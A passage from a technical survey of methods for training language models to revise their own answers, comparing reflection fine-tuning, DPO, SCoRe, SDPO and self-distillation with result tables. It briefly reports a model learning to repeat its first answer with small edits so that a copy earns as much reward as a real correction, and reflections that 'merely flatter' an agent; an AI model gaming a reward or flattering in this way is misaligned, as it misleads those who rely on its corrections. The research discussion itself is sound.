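Li and colleagues used the second and third of these targets. They had three small open models answer questions from 17 datasets, covering logic, mathematics, code, reading and other subjects. When an answer didn't match the reference, they told the model only that it was wrong. The same model then wrote a reflection and a revision. They prompted it to review the failed solution, locate the error, suggest a cause and plan a correction. They collected about 460,000 reflections by varying the prompts and sampling repeatedly, but only about 14% led to a correct revision.

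They trained on this data in four ways:

- **One-stage SFT.** The model learns to write the reflection and the revision together, using only records where the revision was correct.
- **Two-stage SFT.** The model learns from the same records, first to write the reflection and then to write the revision with the reflection in view.
- **DPO by outcome.** Each pair has two reflections on the same wrong answer. The preferred one led to a correct revision and the other did not.
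- **DPO by GPT-4o's choice.** Both reflections led to correct revisions, and GPT-4o picked the better one.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and BIG-bench is a varied collection of reasoning tasks.

| Llama-3-8B | LogiQA | MATH | MBPP | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 30.2 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| Untrained, second attempt | 38.8 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 52.4 |
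| Untrained, reflection and second attempt | 36.2 | 16.0 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| One-stage SFT | 43.8 | 23.6 | 29.6 | 71.2 |
| Two-stage SFT | 49.4 | 14.5 | 42.4 | 45.4 |
| DPO by outcome | 41.8 | 15.2 | 48.8 | 63.0 |
| DPO by GPT-4o's choice | 39.2 | 14.8 | 47.4 | 59.6 |

No method wins everywhere. One-stage SFT did best on MATH and BIG-bench, but on MBPP it did much worse than no training at all. The order of the two SFT methods also depends on the model. On BIG-bench, one-stage training was far ahead for Llama, while for Mistral-7B it reached 51.6% and two-stage training 71.1%. This is odd, because the two losses add up to the same thing:

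log p(c, y₁ | x, y₀) = log p(c | x, y₀) + log p(y₁ | x, y₀, c)

The methods differ only in whether the model learns both parts at once or one after the other, so such a large reversal suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of each training run. DPO was steadier. On every test and for both models, it did slightly better with pairs chosen by the reflections' outcomes than with pairs chosen by GPT-4o.

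The gains are also easy to overestimate. The model revised only answers that the reference had shown to be wrong, so it could not spoil a correct one. On a multiple-choice test, knowing that the first answer was wrong is a strong hint. LogiQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would go from 30.2% to about 53%, higher than any score in the LogiQA column. The LogiQA scores are therefore poor evidence that the reflections found real errors. Answers to MATH problems are much harder to guess, so the rise from 14.4% to 23.6% is more convincing, but only one of the four methods produced it.

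Li and colleagues also tested the trained models on LogiQA without the reference, using the untrained model to judge whether each first answer needed revision. Three of the scores changed by less than 1.5 points, but the score for one-stage SFT fell from 43.8% to 32.8%.

### Training on the critique alone

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, left out the separate revision. Their method, Self-Critique Fine-Tuning, starts with a model that reasons at length before answering. It solves a mathematics problem and then critiques its solution, and the critique ends with an answer of its own. The filter compares this answer with the reference:

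A = 1 if the critique reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

The first answer y₀ may be right or wrong, so the training data contains both critiques that correct a mistake and critiques that confirm a correct solution. The loss for a critique c is −log p(c | x, y₀; θ), averaged over the records that pass the filter. A critique can pass even if it misdescribes the error, or ignores y₀ and solves the problem again.

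The models' first answers improved even though the models were never trained to write a solution directly after a question. The table shows average accuracy on four math and science tests. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on the same number of its own correct solutions.

| Model | Before training | Own correct solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
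| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

The 61.7 for the 7B model is slightly inflated because it is the best result from seven mixtures of corrections and confirmations, which Wang and colleagues compared on the same tests. The best mixture had 1,000 corrections and 500 confirmations, and the other six scored between 60.2 and 60.8. All seven still beat training on correct solutions. Part of the advantage may come from the choice of problems, since a correction always concerns a problem the model had just failed, while its own correct solutions tend to come from easier ones.

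In a separate test of the critiques themselves, Wang and colleagues had the 7B model critique and correct another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Seven of those answers were correct at the start. Before training, the 7B model fixed one answer and broke two, leaving 6 correct. After training, it fixed four and broke one, leaving 10. These are small numbers, but the untrained model would have done far better by ignoring the answers it was given, since the 7B model solves 55.6% of the same problems when it works alone.

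A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded both correct answers and reflections that GPT-4o rated highly. The 7B model's average rose to 65.1, and the critic then fixed nine of the 30 answers and still broke only one. Because GPT-4o is an outside model, this second gain did not come purely from the 7B model's own feedback.

### Improving an answer without a critique

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ARIES*, dropped the reflection altogether. Their model reads the prompt, an earlier answer and a fixed instruction z, which tells it to polish the answer if it is good enough and otherwise to start again. Training begins with pairs of a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ from existing public datasets. The supervised loss is

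SFT loss = −log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁺ | x, y⁻, z)

The first term trains the generator and the second trains the reviser. Preference training follows. Write r(y | d) for the change in the log-probability of answer y since this stage began, when the model has draft d in view, and let V(d) = λ · ( r(y⁺ | d) − r(y⁻ | d) ). Then

refinement loss = (½ − V(y⁻))² + (½ − V(y⁺))²

The first term teaches the model to replace a worse draft with the better answer, which raises the fix rate. The second teaches it to keep a good draft, which lowers the break rate. Both terms have a fixed target, so they stop changing the model once V reaches ½. Training combines this loss with ordinary DPO so that first answers improve at the same time.

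The model then produces its own data. For each of 5,000 new prompts, it writes an answer and revises it three times. The researchers turn these four versions into a preference pair in one of two ways. The simpler way is to treat the last version as better than the first, without checking that it is. The other is to use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to pair the highest-scoring version with the lowest. After training on these pairs, the model goes through a second round with 10,000 prompts.

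Zeng and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow general instructions. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Training | First answer | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| DPO with independent samples, round 2 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
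| ARIES after SFT | 15.9 | 20.0 |
| ARIES before self-generated data | 19.1 | 28.8 |
| ARIES with first and last versions, round 2 | 28.4 | 41.3 |
| ARIES with the reward model, round 2 | 45.0 | 62.3 |

Training for the second row used the same reward model as for the last, but the pairs came from answers that the model had written independently. This greatly improved the model's first answers but not its ability to revise them. Without the adjustment for length, three revisions lowered its win rate from 33.5% to 27.8%.

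The simple rule assumes that revisions are better than first answers, which is false for most untrained models. It worked here because the researchers had already trained the reviser on outside data, but it still let some bad pairs through. On separate prompts scored by a reward model, three revisions improved answers less after the second round than after the first. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to noise in the unfiltered data. When they filtered the data with the reward model, the benefit grew.

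In mathematics, revision helped less as the first answers got better. On MATH, it added 12.7 points after the SFT stage and 1.4 points at the end of the second round. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model lacked training in mathematics.

### Why copying past corrections can fail

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two problems with supervised fine-tuning on self-generated corrections. They tried two kinds of data, one that paired a wrong answer with a correct answer to the same problem and one that kept the records in which the model had successfully corrected itself.

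Offline data is a problem for the reviser too, because the model's mistakes change during training while the data contains only errors it made beforehand. As training went on, the model got better at correcting those old errors and worse at correcting its new ones. For example, if the model often dropped minus signs before training, the data will contain many such errors, but the trained model may rarely make them and have other weaknesses instead.

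The other problem is that the model may learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it with only small edits. On the training problems, a good first answer followed by a copy earns as much reward as a real correction, and it is easier to learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with the first problem by using fresh answers, but Kumar and colleagues found that it led to the same behaviour.

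Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, discourages the model from simply improving its first answer without learning to revise. In the first phase, the model earns reward for a good second answer while a constraint keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so it has to learn to correct them. In the second phase, both answers earn reward, and a bonus favours second answers that improve on the first. They report that the benefit of self-correction was 15.6 percentage points higher than with the original Gemini models on MATH, and 9.1 points higher on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

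In *Learning to Self-Correct through Chain-of-Thought Verification*, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to check and correct a solution once could also improve it further over several corrections in a row. The task was 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short conditions. Checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one, so this is one of the favourable cases that Kamoi and colleagues describe.

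### Reflections that mostly approve

A reviser can also learn to approve too much if its training data contains few mistakes. In *Reflect-RL*, Zhou, Du and Li (2024) trained a small model to comment on the decisions of an agent that searches through files, drives a simulated taxi or does simulated household tasks. GPT-4 wrote the example reflections while doing the tasks itself. Most of its decisions were good, so most of its reflections were favourable. The researchers warn that a model trained only on these might "merely flatter" the agent.

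The researchers deliberately added mistakes to successful attempts. At each step, they replaced the action with a random one, told GPT-4 that this action was poor, and asked it to explain why and plan a recovery. With these examples in the training data, the agent found the right file in 36% of the easier searches and 17% of the harder ones, compared with 33% and 12% without them. The improvement is modest but in the expected direction.

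Li and colleagues' training data had the opposite imbalance, because their models reflected only on wrong answers. A model trained on such data gets no practice at recognising a correct answer and needs an external signal to stop revising. Wang and colleagues avoid both imbalances by mixing corrections with confirmations.

Zhou and colleagues also tried using one model both to reflect and to act, but trained it with reinforcement learning only on its actions. This made its reflections much worse, so they used two models and froze the one that reflects. In a closed loop, one model usually both generates and revises, so training it only to generate could make it worse at revising in the same way.

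### Self-Distillation Zero

He and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a method with two phases. In the first, the model learns to revise. For mathematics, the data came from these steps:

1. The model writes one answer to each of 10,000 questions. A checker compares the answers with the references, and about half are right.
2. A fixed sentence tells the model the result. After a wrong answer, it reads "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." After a right one, it reads that it should rephrase the solution.
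3. The model writes three revisions of each answer, 30,000 in total.
4. The checker rejects revisions with a wrong final answer, and 6,000 records go into the training set.

The 6,000 are probably not all the revisions that passed, since half of the 30,000 only rephrased answers that were already right. He and colleagues found in a separate test on number puzzles that the filter matters a good deal. The fixed sentence replaces c in each record, so the model gets a verdict without an explanation, and any diagnosis of the error has to come in the revision.

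The training loss has two parts:

revision loss = −log p(y₁ | x, y₀, c)

generation loss = −log p(y₀, c, y₁ | x)

The second part makes the whole record the target, including the mistake. It splits into three pieces:

−log p(y₀ | x) − log p(c | x, y₀) − log p(y₁ | x, y₀, c)

The first piece trains the model to repeat its first answers, including the wrong ones. This can still help because the middle piece teaches the model to write "Wait" after a wrong answer and to move on to rephrasing after a right one, so it practises judging its own work without being told whether the answer was right. The last piece is the revision loss again.

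In the second phase, the model answers 9,000 new questions once each. A frozen copy of the model from the end of the first phase acts as the reviser and sees each answer and the checker's verdict on it. The generator sees only the question and learns from the reviser by self-distillation.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The average covers eight tests of mathematics and programming. The last three columns come from 1,000 attempts at AIME 2024 problems, in which the model revised each answer after being told whether that answer was right.

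| Model | Average | First answer | Revised answer | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.8 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 2.7 |
| After phase 1 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 15.0 |
| After phases 1 and 2 | 60.3 | 68.3 | 73.6 | 16.7 |
| Phase 1 with the generation loss only | 56.4 | 65.4 | 67.9 | 7.2 |
| Phase 1 with the revision loss only | 52.2 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 12.1 |
| Phase 2 only | 51.4 | 61.2 | 62.2 | 2.6 |

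The correction rate is the gain from revision divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. After phase 1, for example, it is (71.7 − 66.7) / (100 − 66.7), or 15.0%. The rate is net, so each correct answer the model made wrong cancels one it fixed. For a second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the average rose from 41.1 to 50.3 and then to 51.5.

Keeping the mistakes in the training data seems to have helped. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen only on its own correct answers, with a larger sampling budget, its average score was 54.3, compared with 57.6 after phase 1. But the phase 1 model's first answers on AIME 2024 averaged 8,458 tokens, up from 3,708 before training, so some of the gain could have come from longer reasoning. This is less of a concern because the final model averaged 3,518 tokens.

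Both losses contribute. Training with the revision loss alone made the model a fairly good reviser but raised its average by only 2.4 points. Training with the generation loss alone raised the average almost as much as using both, but the correction rate was less than half as high. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the correction rate only to 4.9%, which fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that this kind of training does little for self-correction.

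Phase 1 is also supervised fine-tuning on old mistakes, which Kumar and colleagues found unreliable, yet here the model got better at correcting its own new answers. However, SCoRe's model has to decide whether its first answer needs changing, while He and colleagues' reviser is given the verdict, both in training and in this test. The 15.0% therefore shows that the model can use a verdict, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would correct itself without one.

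The method also needs reference answers or tests during training. He and colleagues applied it only to models that answer without long hidden reasoning. When they used a related method to train a model with such reasoning switched on, the model got worse.

The last row of the table supports the claim that a loop needs a competent reviser. When He and colleagues ran the second phase on the original model, without first teaching it to revise, the average rose by only 1.6 points and the correction rate did not improve, even though the model still received a verdict on every answer and a target for every token. Once the model could revise, more practice at revising added little. When they moved 3,000 examples from the second phase to the first, the average after the first phase rose from 57.6 to 57.8, and the final average fell from 60.3 to 59.1.

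## Learning from a copy of the model that sees the feedback

In the second phase of their method, He and colleagues saved no revisions, but trained the generator to match a frozen copy that saw the checker's verdict. Several methods from 2026 build the whole loop this way:

1. The model reads the prompt x and writes an answer y₀.
2. The copy receives extra information f. This can be an error message, a reflection on the answer or a reference solution.
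3. The copy reads x and f and then goes through y₀ one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, but it writes nothing itself.
4. Training moves the model's own probabilities, computed without f, towards the copy's.

Step 3 is much faster than writing a new answer because y₀ already exists, so the copy can process all its positions in parallel.

### How the copy marks an error

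Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). They illustrate it with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." A Python range stops just before its second argument, so the function should now use `range(1, n)`.

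After reading the feedback, the copy agrees with the model about most of the answer and disagrees about the end of the range. The size of the disagreement over a token v at position t is

mark(v) = log( p(v | x, f, wₜ; θ′) / p(v | x, wₜ; θ) )

where wₜ is the answer up to that point. Training makes tokens with a positive mark more likely and tokens with a negative mark less likely. Suppose that after `range(1, n` the model gives probability 0.9 to a plus sign and 0.1 to a closing bracket, while the copy gives 0.2 and 0.8 (toy numbers). The plus sign gets a mark of −1.50 and the bracket +2.08. Where the two agree, the mark is zero. The marks therefore show both where the answer went wrong and what should have come next, although nobody gave the copy a corrected function.

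In this example, the prompt asked for the numbers from 1 to n, and the first answer returned exactly those. That answer is wrong only because the feedback changes the task. If a user had typed the feedback by mistake, training would have penalised a correct token just as precisely.

With offline SFT, the copy would instead write a new function, a checker would test it, and the model would learn to imitate every token of it equally. If the new function happened to use a loop, the model would learn to write the loop, and the training example wouldn't show that the model's own attempt needed only one small edit. SFT also needs at least one successful revision, whereas the marks exist for every failed answer.

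The usual alternative is reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to a question and gives every token in an answer the same score, the answer's reward minus the group's average. When all the answers fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### What SDPO achieved

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. The last column shows how much the model forgot, measured by its average score on other tests of instruction following, writing and general knowledge.

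| Training | LiveCodeBench v6 | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SFT on the copy's successful answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SFT also needed twice as many generated answers, because both the model and the copy had to write them. Its data came from the copy as it was before training, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, since SDPO reached 48.8% even with a copy frozen at the start. Learning from its own answers seems to have helped the model more than imitating the copy's.

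The model trained on the same 131 problems it was tested on, although training used only half of the unit tests. The 48.8% therefore measures how well feedback helps a model master a small set of problems, and is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new ones.

Accuracy depended heavily on the content of f. It was 39.9% with test output alone, 42.6% with one of the model's own successful attempts at the same problem (when there was one), and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed answer to the copy's prompt lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. The copy then tended to repeat the failed approach. When it wrote its own answers, 30% produced the same test output as the first attempt, up from 10%. Methods that show the reviser y₀ before it revises may have the same problem.

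The copy can be useful even when it can't solve the problem itself. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on one hard problem at a time. On almost all of these problems, the untrained copy succeeded no more than 1% of the time, even with feedback. On the nine hardest, SDPO still found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the context. One problem was solved only by SDPO, after 321 attempts. Offline SFT would have had no correct revision to train on.

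SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small, older model.

### Written reflections

An error message often shows that a program failed but not which decision caused the failure. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model first interprets the message by writing a reflection on the likely cause after a failed attempt. It then adds any reusable lesson to a "playbook", a list that stays in the copy's prompt for later problems. It also labels existing entries as helpful, harmful or neutral, and a pruning step removes those with at least as many harmful labels as helpful ones. The copy sees the reflection, the playbook and any earlier solution to the problem.

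One task, Manufactoria, is to write programs that accept or reject a tape of coloured symbols, using an unusual small language. In one published example, the program should accept any tape containing the sequence BRBR.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Problem | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | The program refers to a state that does not exist | Declare every state that the program refers to |
| 2 | 84% | It rejects tapes that begin with another symbol | Skip symbols outside the pattern |
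| 3 | 96% | It loops forever when the tape runs out | Skip symbols while the tape lasts, then reject |
| 4 | 100% | None | The program itself becomes an example |

A plain pass-or-fail reward would have been zero for the first three attempts.

Zhang and colleagues gave the model one attempt per problem at each update, so it rarely had a success to learn from. On new Manufactoria problems, a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model solved 0.4% before training, 1.0% after SDPO and 35.8% with reflections and the playbook. The gains over SDPO were much smaller elsewhere. On a simulation of bouncing balls, accuracy was 4.3% with reflections and the playbook, compared with 1.0% for SDPO. On a financial labelling task, where the model already succeeded fairly often, accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 50.3% for the stronger of two SDPO versions.

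The reflection mattered most of the three additions to the copy's prompt on Manufactoria. The full method passed 77.0% of individual tests. The pass rate fell to 51.4% without reflections, 60.7% without the playbook, and 60.2% without earlier solutions.

The method improved faster than GRPO early in training, although GRPO used eight attempts per problem. This comparison counts only attempts, not the reflections and playbook entries the method also has to generate. Later progress was less steady, and accuracy on the easier bouncing-ball task declined after about 60 steps. The researchers suggest switching to GRPO once the model succeeds regularly.

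### Lessons collected over many attempts

The agent in *Reflexion* needed its stored lessons every time it tried a task. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) uses such a memory only during training, and only the copy of the model reads it. The memory has three levels: the raw attempts at each problem, the strategies and lessons that the model draws from them, and patterns that recur across similar problems.

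With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on science questions rose from 74.4% under SDPO to 77.2%, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 47.9% to 51.7%. With OLMo3-Instruct-7B, science accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73.3% and LiveCodeBench accuracy from 45.0% to 51.1%. The paper highlights gains of up to 13.6%, but these are relative, and the largest absolute gain is 6.1 percentage points.

The researchers also varied what could change during training:

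| Qwen3-8B | Science questions | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO, no memory | 74.4 | 47.9 |
| Memory discarded after every step | 75.7 | 48.1 |
| Memory grows, model frozen | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| Memory frozen, model trained | 65.0 | 47.5 |
| Both change together | 77.2 | 51.7 |

On science questions, about half of the gain came from reflecting on the current batch, and the rest came from keeping the lessons. On programming, nearly all of the gain came from keeping the lessons, perhaps because successful programs are rarer and the model has to combine what it learns from many attempts.

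In the fourth row, lessons collected by an earlier version of the model were worse than no lessons. Liu and colleagues compare this frozen memory with their full method, but it also scored 9.4 points below SDPO on science questions. In biology, accuracy was 44.6% with the frozen memory and 63.6% without a memory. The researchers attribute the weak result to a growing mismatch between the fixed memory and the changing model. Their method has been tested only where the model encounters the same problems repeatedly, which gives it many chances to replace old lessons.

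### Follow-up messages from users

A message such as "Don't include n" could also come from a user. In March 2026, Kleine Buening, who also worked on SDPO, and colleagues studied learning from users' follow-up messages. In this kind of loop, the training data comes from conversations with the deployed model, so nobody has to write a better answer or choose between two. After a user replies to an answer, the copy reads the reply and scores the original answer again, and the model trains on the difference between the two scores.

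Follow-up messages are less reliable than unit tests. A user may be mistaken, change the subject, or ask for something that suits only one conversation. If one person wants a list without n, training on that message makes the shorter list more likely for everyone. Hübotter and colleagues name misleading feedback as a limitation of SDPO and leave open whether it works on open-ended tasks without a checker.

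### Refreshing the copy

Some methods give the copy a reference solution. One of these, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), keeps the copy frozen to stabilize training. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what such a copy teaches a model that has already made a mistake.

The frozen copy scored wrong answers that Qwen3-8B had given to AIME problems. At the end of a wrong answer, the copy gave stopping an average probability of 94.5%. Where the model had started to reconsider with a word such as "Wait", the copy gave that word a probability of only 22.0%. Training towards this copy therefore encourages the model to stop after a wrong answer, even though the copy has seen the solution.

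The likely reason is that the model usually ends its answers in much the same way with or without the solution. In a second set of measurements, the untrained model's probability of stopping was 92.6% without the solution and 90.4% with it.

Yin and colleagues gave the copy the model's new weights after every update, so that any improvement in revising also improves the next round of guidance. The copy sees the first 512 tokens of the reference solution and is told to solve the problem in its own way. Over 200 training steps, its probability of stopping after a wrong answer fell from 90.4% to 41.3%, and its probability of producing the reconsidering word rose from 32.8% to 77.4%.

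Second, they added SFT on short rewrites to keep the answers from growing too long. The model rewrites its own answer as a direct solution, without seeing the reference. The filter keeps a rewrite only if it:

- is shorter than the original and ends naturally
- contains no phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually"
- gives the correct final answer, with no wrong final answer before it
- makes sense on its own and does not repeat itself

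Of 3,200 rewrites, 2,296 passed. The kept rewrites were 84% shorter than the originals.

The table shows average accuracy on four sets of 30 competition problems, with 12 attempts at each problem. Qwen3's "thinking mode", in which it writes long reasoning before its answer, was off except in the last row.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.51 | 3,922 |
| OPSD | 30.35 | 6,009 |
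| OPSD, forced to use 16,384 tokens | 30.76 | 16,384 |
| Frozen copy, with rewrites | 41.04 | 8,723 |
| Refreshed copy | 65.76 | 19,046 |
| Refreshed copy, with rewrites | 65.97 | 17,561 |
| Untrained, thinking mode on | 62.08 | 18,120 |

The full method beat OPSD by 35.62 points, but refreshing the copy accounts for only part of this. OPSD also puts the reference solution in the user's message, while Yin and colleagues put it in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it. With everything else matched, refreshing the copy instead of freezing it added 25 points with rewrites (up from 41.04%) and 18 points without them (up from 47.99%).

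The last row shows that Qwen3-8B already scored 62.08% before training when thinking mode was on, with answers of about the same length. Much of the training may therefore have restored a way of working that the model already had. The 4-billion-weight model shows the same pattern, scoring 61.88% after training and 60.00% untrained in thinking mode. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, reached only 26.88% after training, against 36.88% untrained in thinking mode. Google's Gemma-4-12B is better evidence of a gain that doesn't depend on longer answers. Its score rose from 56.18% to 63.61%, while its average answer length stayed at about 8,500 tokens.

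### Was the gain only extra length?

The trained Qwen model writes more than four times as much as the untrained one, so Yin and colleagues tested whether extra length alone would help. They made the OPSD model continue with the word "Wait" until it had used a fixed number of tokens. This raised its accuracy by only half a point at about 16,000 tokens, and lowered it from 29.17% to 28.47% at about 8,000.

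In the reverse test, the researchers cut off the new model's answers at about 8,000 tokens. It scored 28.54%, slightly below the ordinary OPSD model, which used only 4,252 tokens. Inserting an instruction to continue reasoning shortly before the limit raised the new model's score to 35.07%. At 16,000 tokens, it scored 52.01% even without the instruction, far ahead of the ordinary model. Length alone does not produce the improvement, but the new model needs long answers to achieve it.

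The rewrites shortened the 8-billion-weight model's answers by 7.8% and left accuracy almost unchanged. The smallest model's accuracy rose by 3.55 points, but its average answer length grew from 12,600 to 19,504 tokens. Training Qwen3-8B on the rewrites alone, without the copy's guidance, reduced its accuracy to at most 2.36%. Although every rewrite had passed a correctness check, training on them taught the model to skip the work needed to reach a correct answer.

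### When a well-informed copy does harm

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found a similar failure in SDPO itself. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, and chose 100 problems that it sometimes solved. They counted ten words that often express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

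| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Average tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that has the full solution has little need to explore or double-check. This becomes a problem when another model learns to write in the same style without having the solution.

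To test this, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two datasets of 800 correct answers each, both of which would have passed a checker. Training on answers written with the full solution in view lowered the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on answers written without help lowered it to 51.0%.

SDPO had the same effect when the copy saw the full solution. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell by 40.7% for the DeepSeek model and 12.1% for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. The paper's abstract gives a maximum drop of 40%, but an appendix reports one of 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. Hiding the solution's reasoning from the copy reduced the damage, but accuracy on AIME 2024 still ended lower than it started.

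To test whether suppressing these words causes harm or is only a symptom of something else, the researchers also trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO and penalised the ten words directly. Its answers became shorter and less accurate, though less so than with SDPO, which supports the view that suppressing uncertainty causes part of the harm. Asking the copy to include more uncertainty did not solve the problem. When it could see the full solution, the average count of these words rose only from 8.8 to 31.4.

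Kim and colleagues attribute SDPO's earlier successes to narrow training tasks. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six types of problem, and LiveCodeBench uses the same 131 problems for training and testing. When they trained Qwen3-8B on at most 128 maths problems, SDPO also did well on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems it fell behind GRPO, and at every training-set size the SDPO-trained model did worse on unfamiliar competition problems than the untrained model. Short, confident answers work when new problems resemble earlier ones, which fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who improved a model that reasons at length by training it on one narrow task at a time.

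### Why refreshing the copy helps in one study and hurts in another

Kim and colleagues also found that updating the copy made matters worse, even when they blended in only 5% of the new weights at a time. Yin and colleagues found the opposite, and SDPO's results on programming lie in between:

| Accuracy | Copy frozen | Copy blended with new weights | Copy replaced at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
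| Hübotter and colleagues, programming | 48.8 | 49.3–50.6 | 36.1 |
| Yin and colleagues, maths with rewrites | 41.0 | 64.5–65.4 | 66.0 |

The amounts of blending differ greatly, so the middle column is only a rough comparison. He et al. took a slower approach, replacing the copy once, after a full pass through the data, and gained at least another 3%.

Refreshing the copy probably amplifies whatever tendency it already has. Yin and colleagues began with a model that had thinking mode off and rarely reconsidered its answers. The copy was slightly more likely to reconsider, and each update built on that small difference. Kim and colleagues mostly began with models that expressed a lot of uncertainty, and the copy's predictions differed from the model's unusually strongly at words such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Each update then made both more confident.

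The starting model cannot fully explain the difference in results. Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, using a frozen copy that saw the full solution. Accuracy rose from 67% to 73% on an easier competition but fell from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024. Yin and colleagues raised the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 73.9%, and to 53.1% when they used a frozen copy.

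The training loss may account for some of this difference. Yin and colleagues used the KL divergence with the copy first, which strongly penalises the model for giving low probability to a token that the copy gives high probability. Kim and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares both sets of probabilities with their average. When Yin and colleagues tried that measure in their method, accuracy was 17.99%, below the untrained model's, and the answers became shorter. The same measure works well enough for SDPO on programming, so it does not always harm training. Repeating Kim and colleagues' experiments with the copy-first KL divergence would show how much of the damage comes from the loss and how much from the copy's access to the solution.

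The GRPO run in the study by Yin and colleagues was probably too short or too weak to show what reinforcement learning can do. It barely changed Qwen3-8B, from 19.51% to 20.28%. Kim and colleagues, also with thinking mode off, found that GRPO improved accuracy on the easier competition by far more than SDPO's 6 points, though the two studies used different tests.

The evidence for large gains in mathematics therefore comes mainly from models with thinking mode off.

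## Filtering by answers that can be checked

Training a model to match a copy's probabilities requires no saved answers, but a developer who does save answers has to choose which ones to keep. For mathematics and code, she can use a checker to choose. The model writes several answers to each problem, and she trains on those that pass. This method is called rejection sampling, and STaR and Re-ReST both use a form of it.

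Write Z(x) for the probability that the model answers problem x correctly. The correct answers that survive the filter have probability

p(y | x, kept) = p(y | x; θ) / Z(x)

and wrong answers have probability 0. Dividing by Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, so the filter has no preference among correct answers. If a quarter of the model's correct answers rest on bad reasoning, so will about a quarter of the training data for that problem. The formula also gives the cost. One accepted answer takes 1/Z(x) attempts on average, which is cheap for a problem the model usually solves and very expensive for one it almost never does.

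### What the filter is worth

He and colleagues measured the value of filtering on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, if the numbers are 3, 7 and 25 and the target is 46, 3 × 7 + 25 is a solution. A program can check any proposed expression by evaluating it. The researchers built several training sets from 8,000 puzzles and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each.

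| Training data | Examples | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.410 | 0.639 |
| Own first attempts, filtered | 6,200 | 0.552 | 0.768 |
| Own revisions, unfiltered | 6,500 | 0.529 | 0.717 |
| Own revisions, filtered | 5,900 | 0.630 | 0.810 |
| LLaMA-70B's answers, filtered | 6,500 | 0.605 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o's answers, filtered | 5,400 | 0.617 | 0.775 |
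| Answers from the same model after GRPO, unfiltered | 8,000 | 0.878 | 0.922 |

Filtering the revisions raised accuracy by ten points and turned them from slightly worse training data than the model's correct first attempts into clearly better data. Training on unfiltered revisions still beat no training by 12 points, so the statement by He and colleagues that noisy revisions "actively hurt" is true only in comparison with cleaner data.

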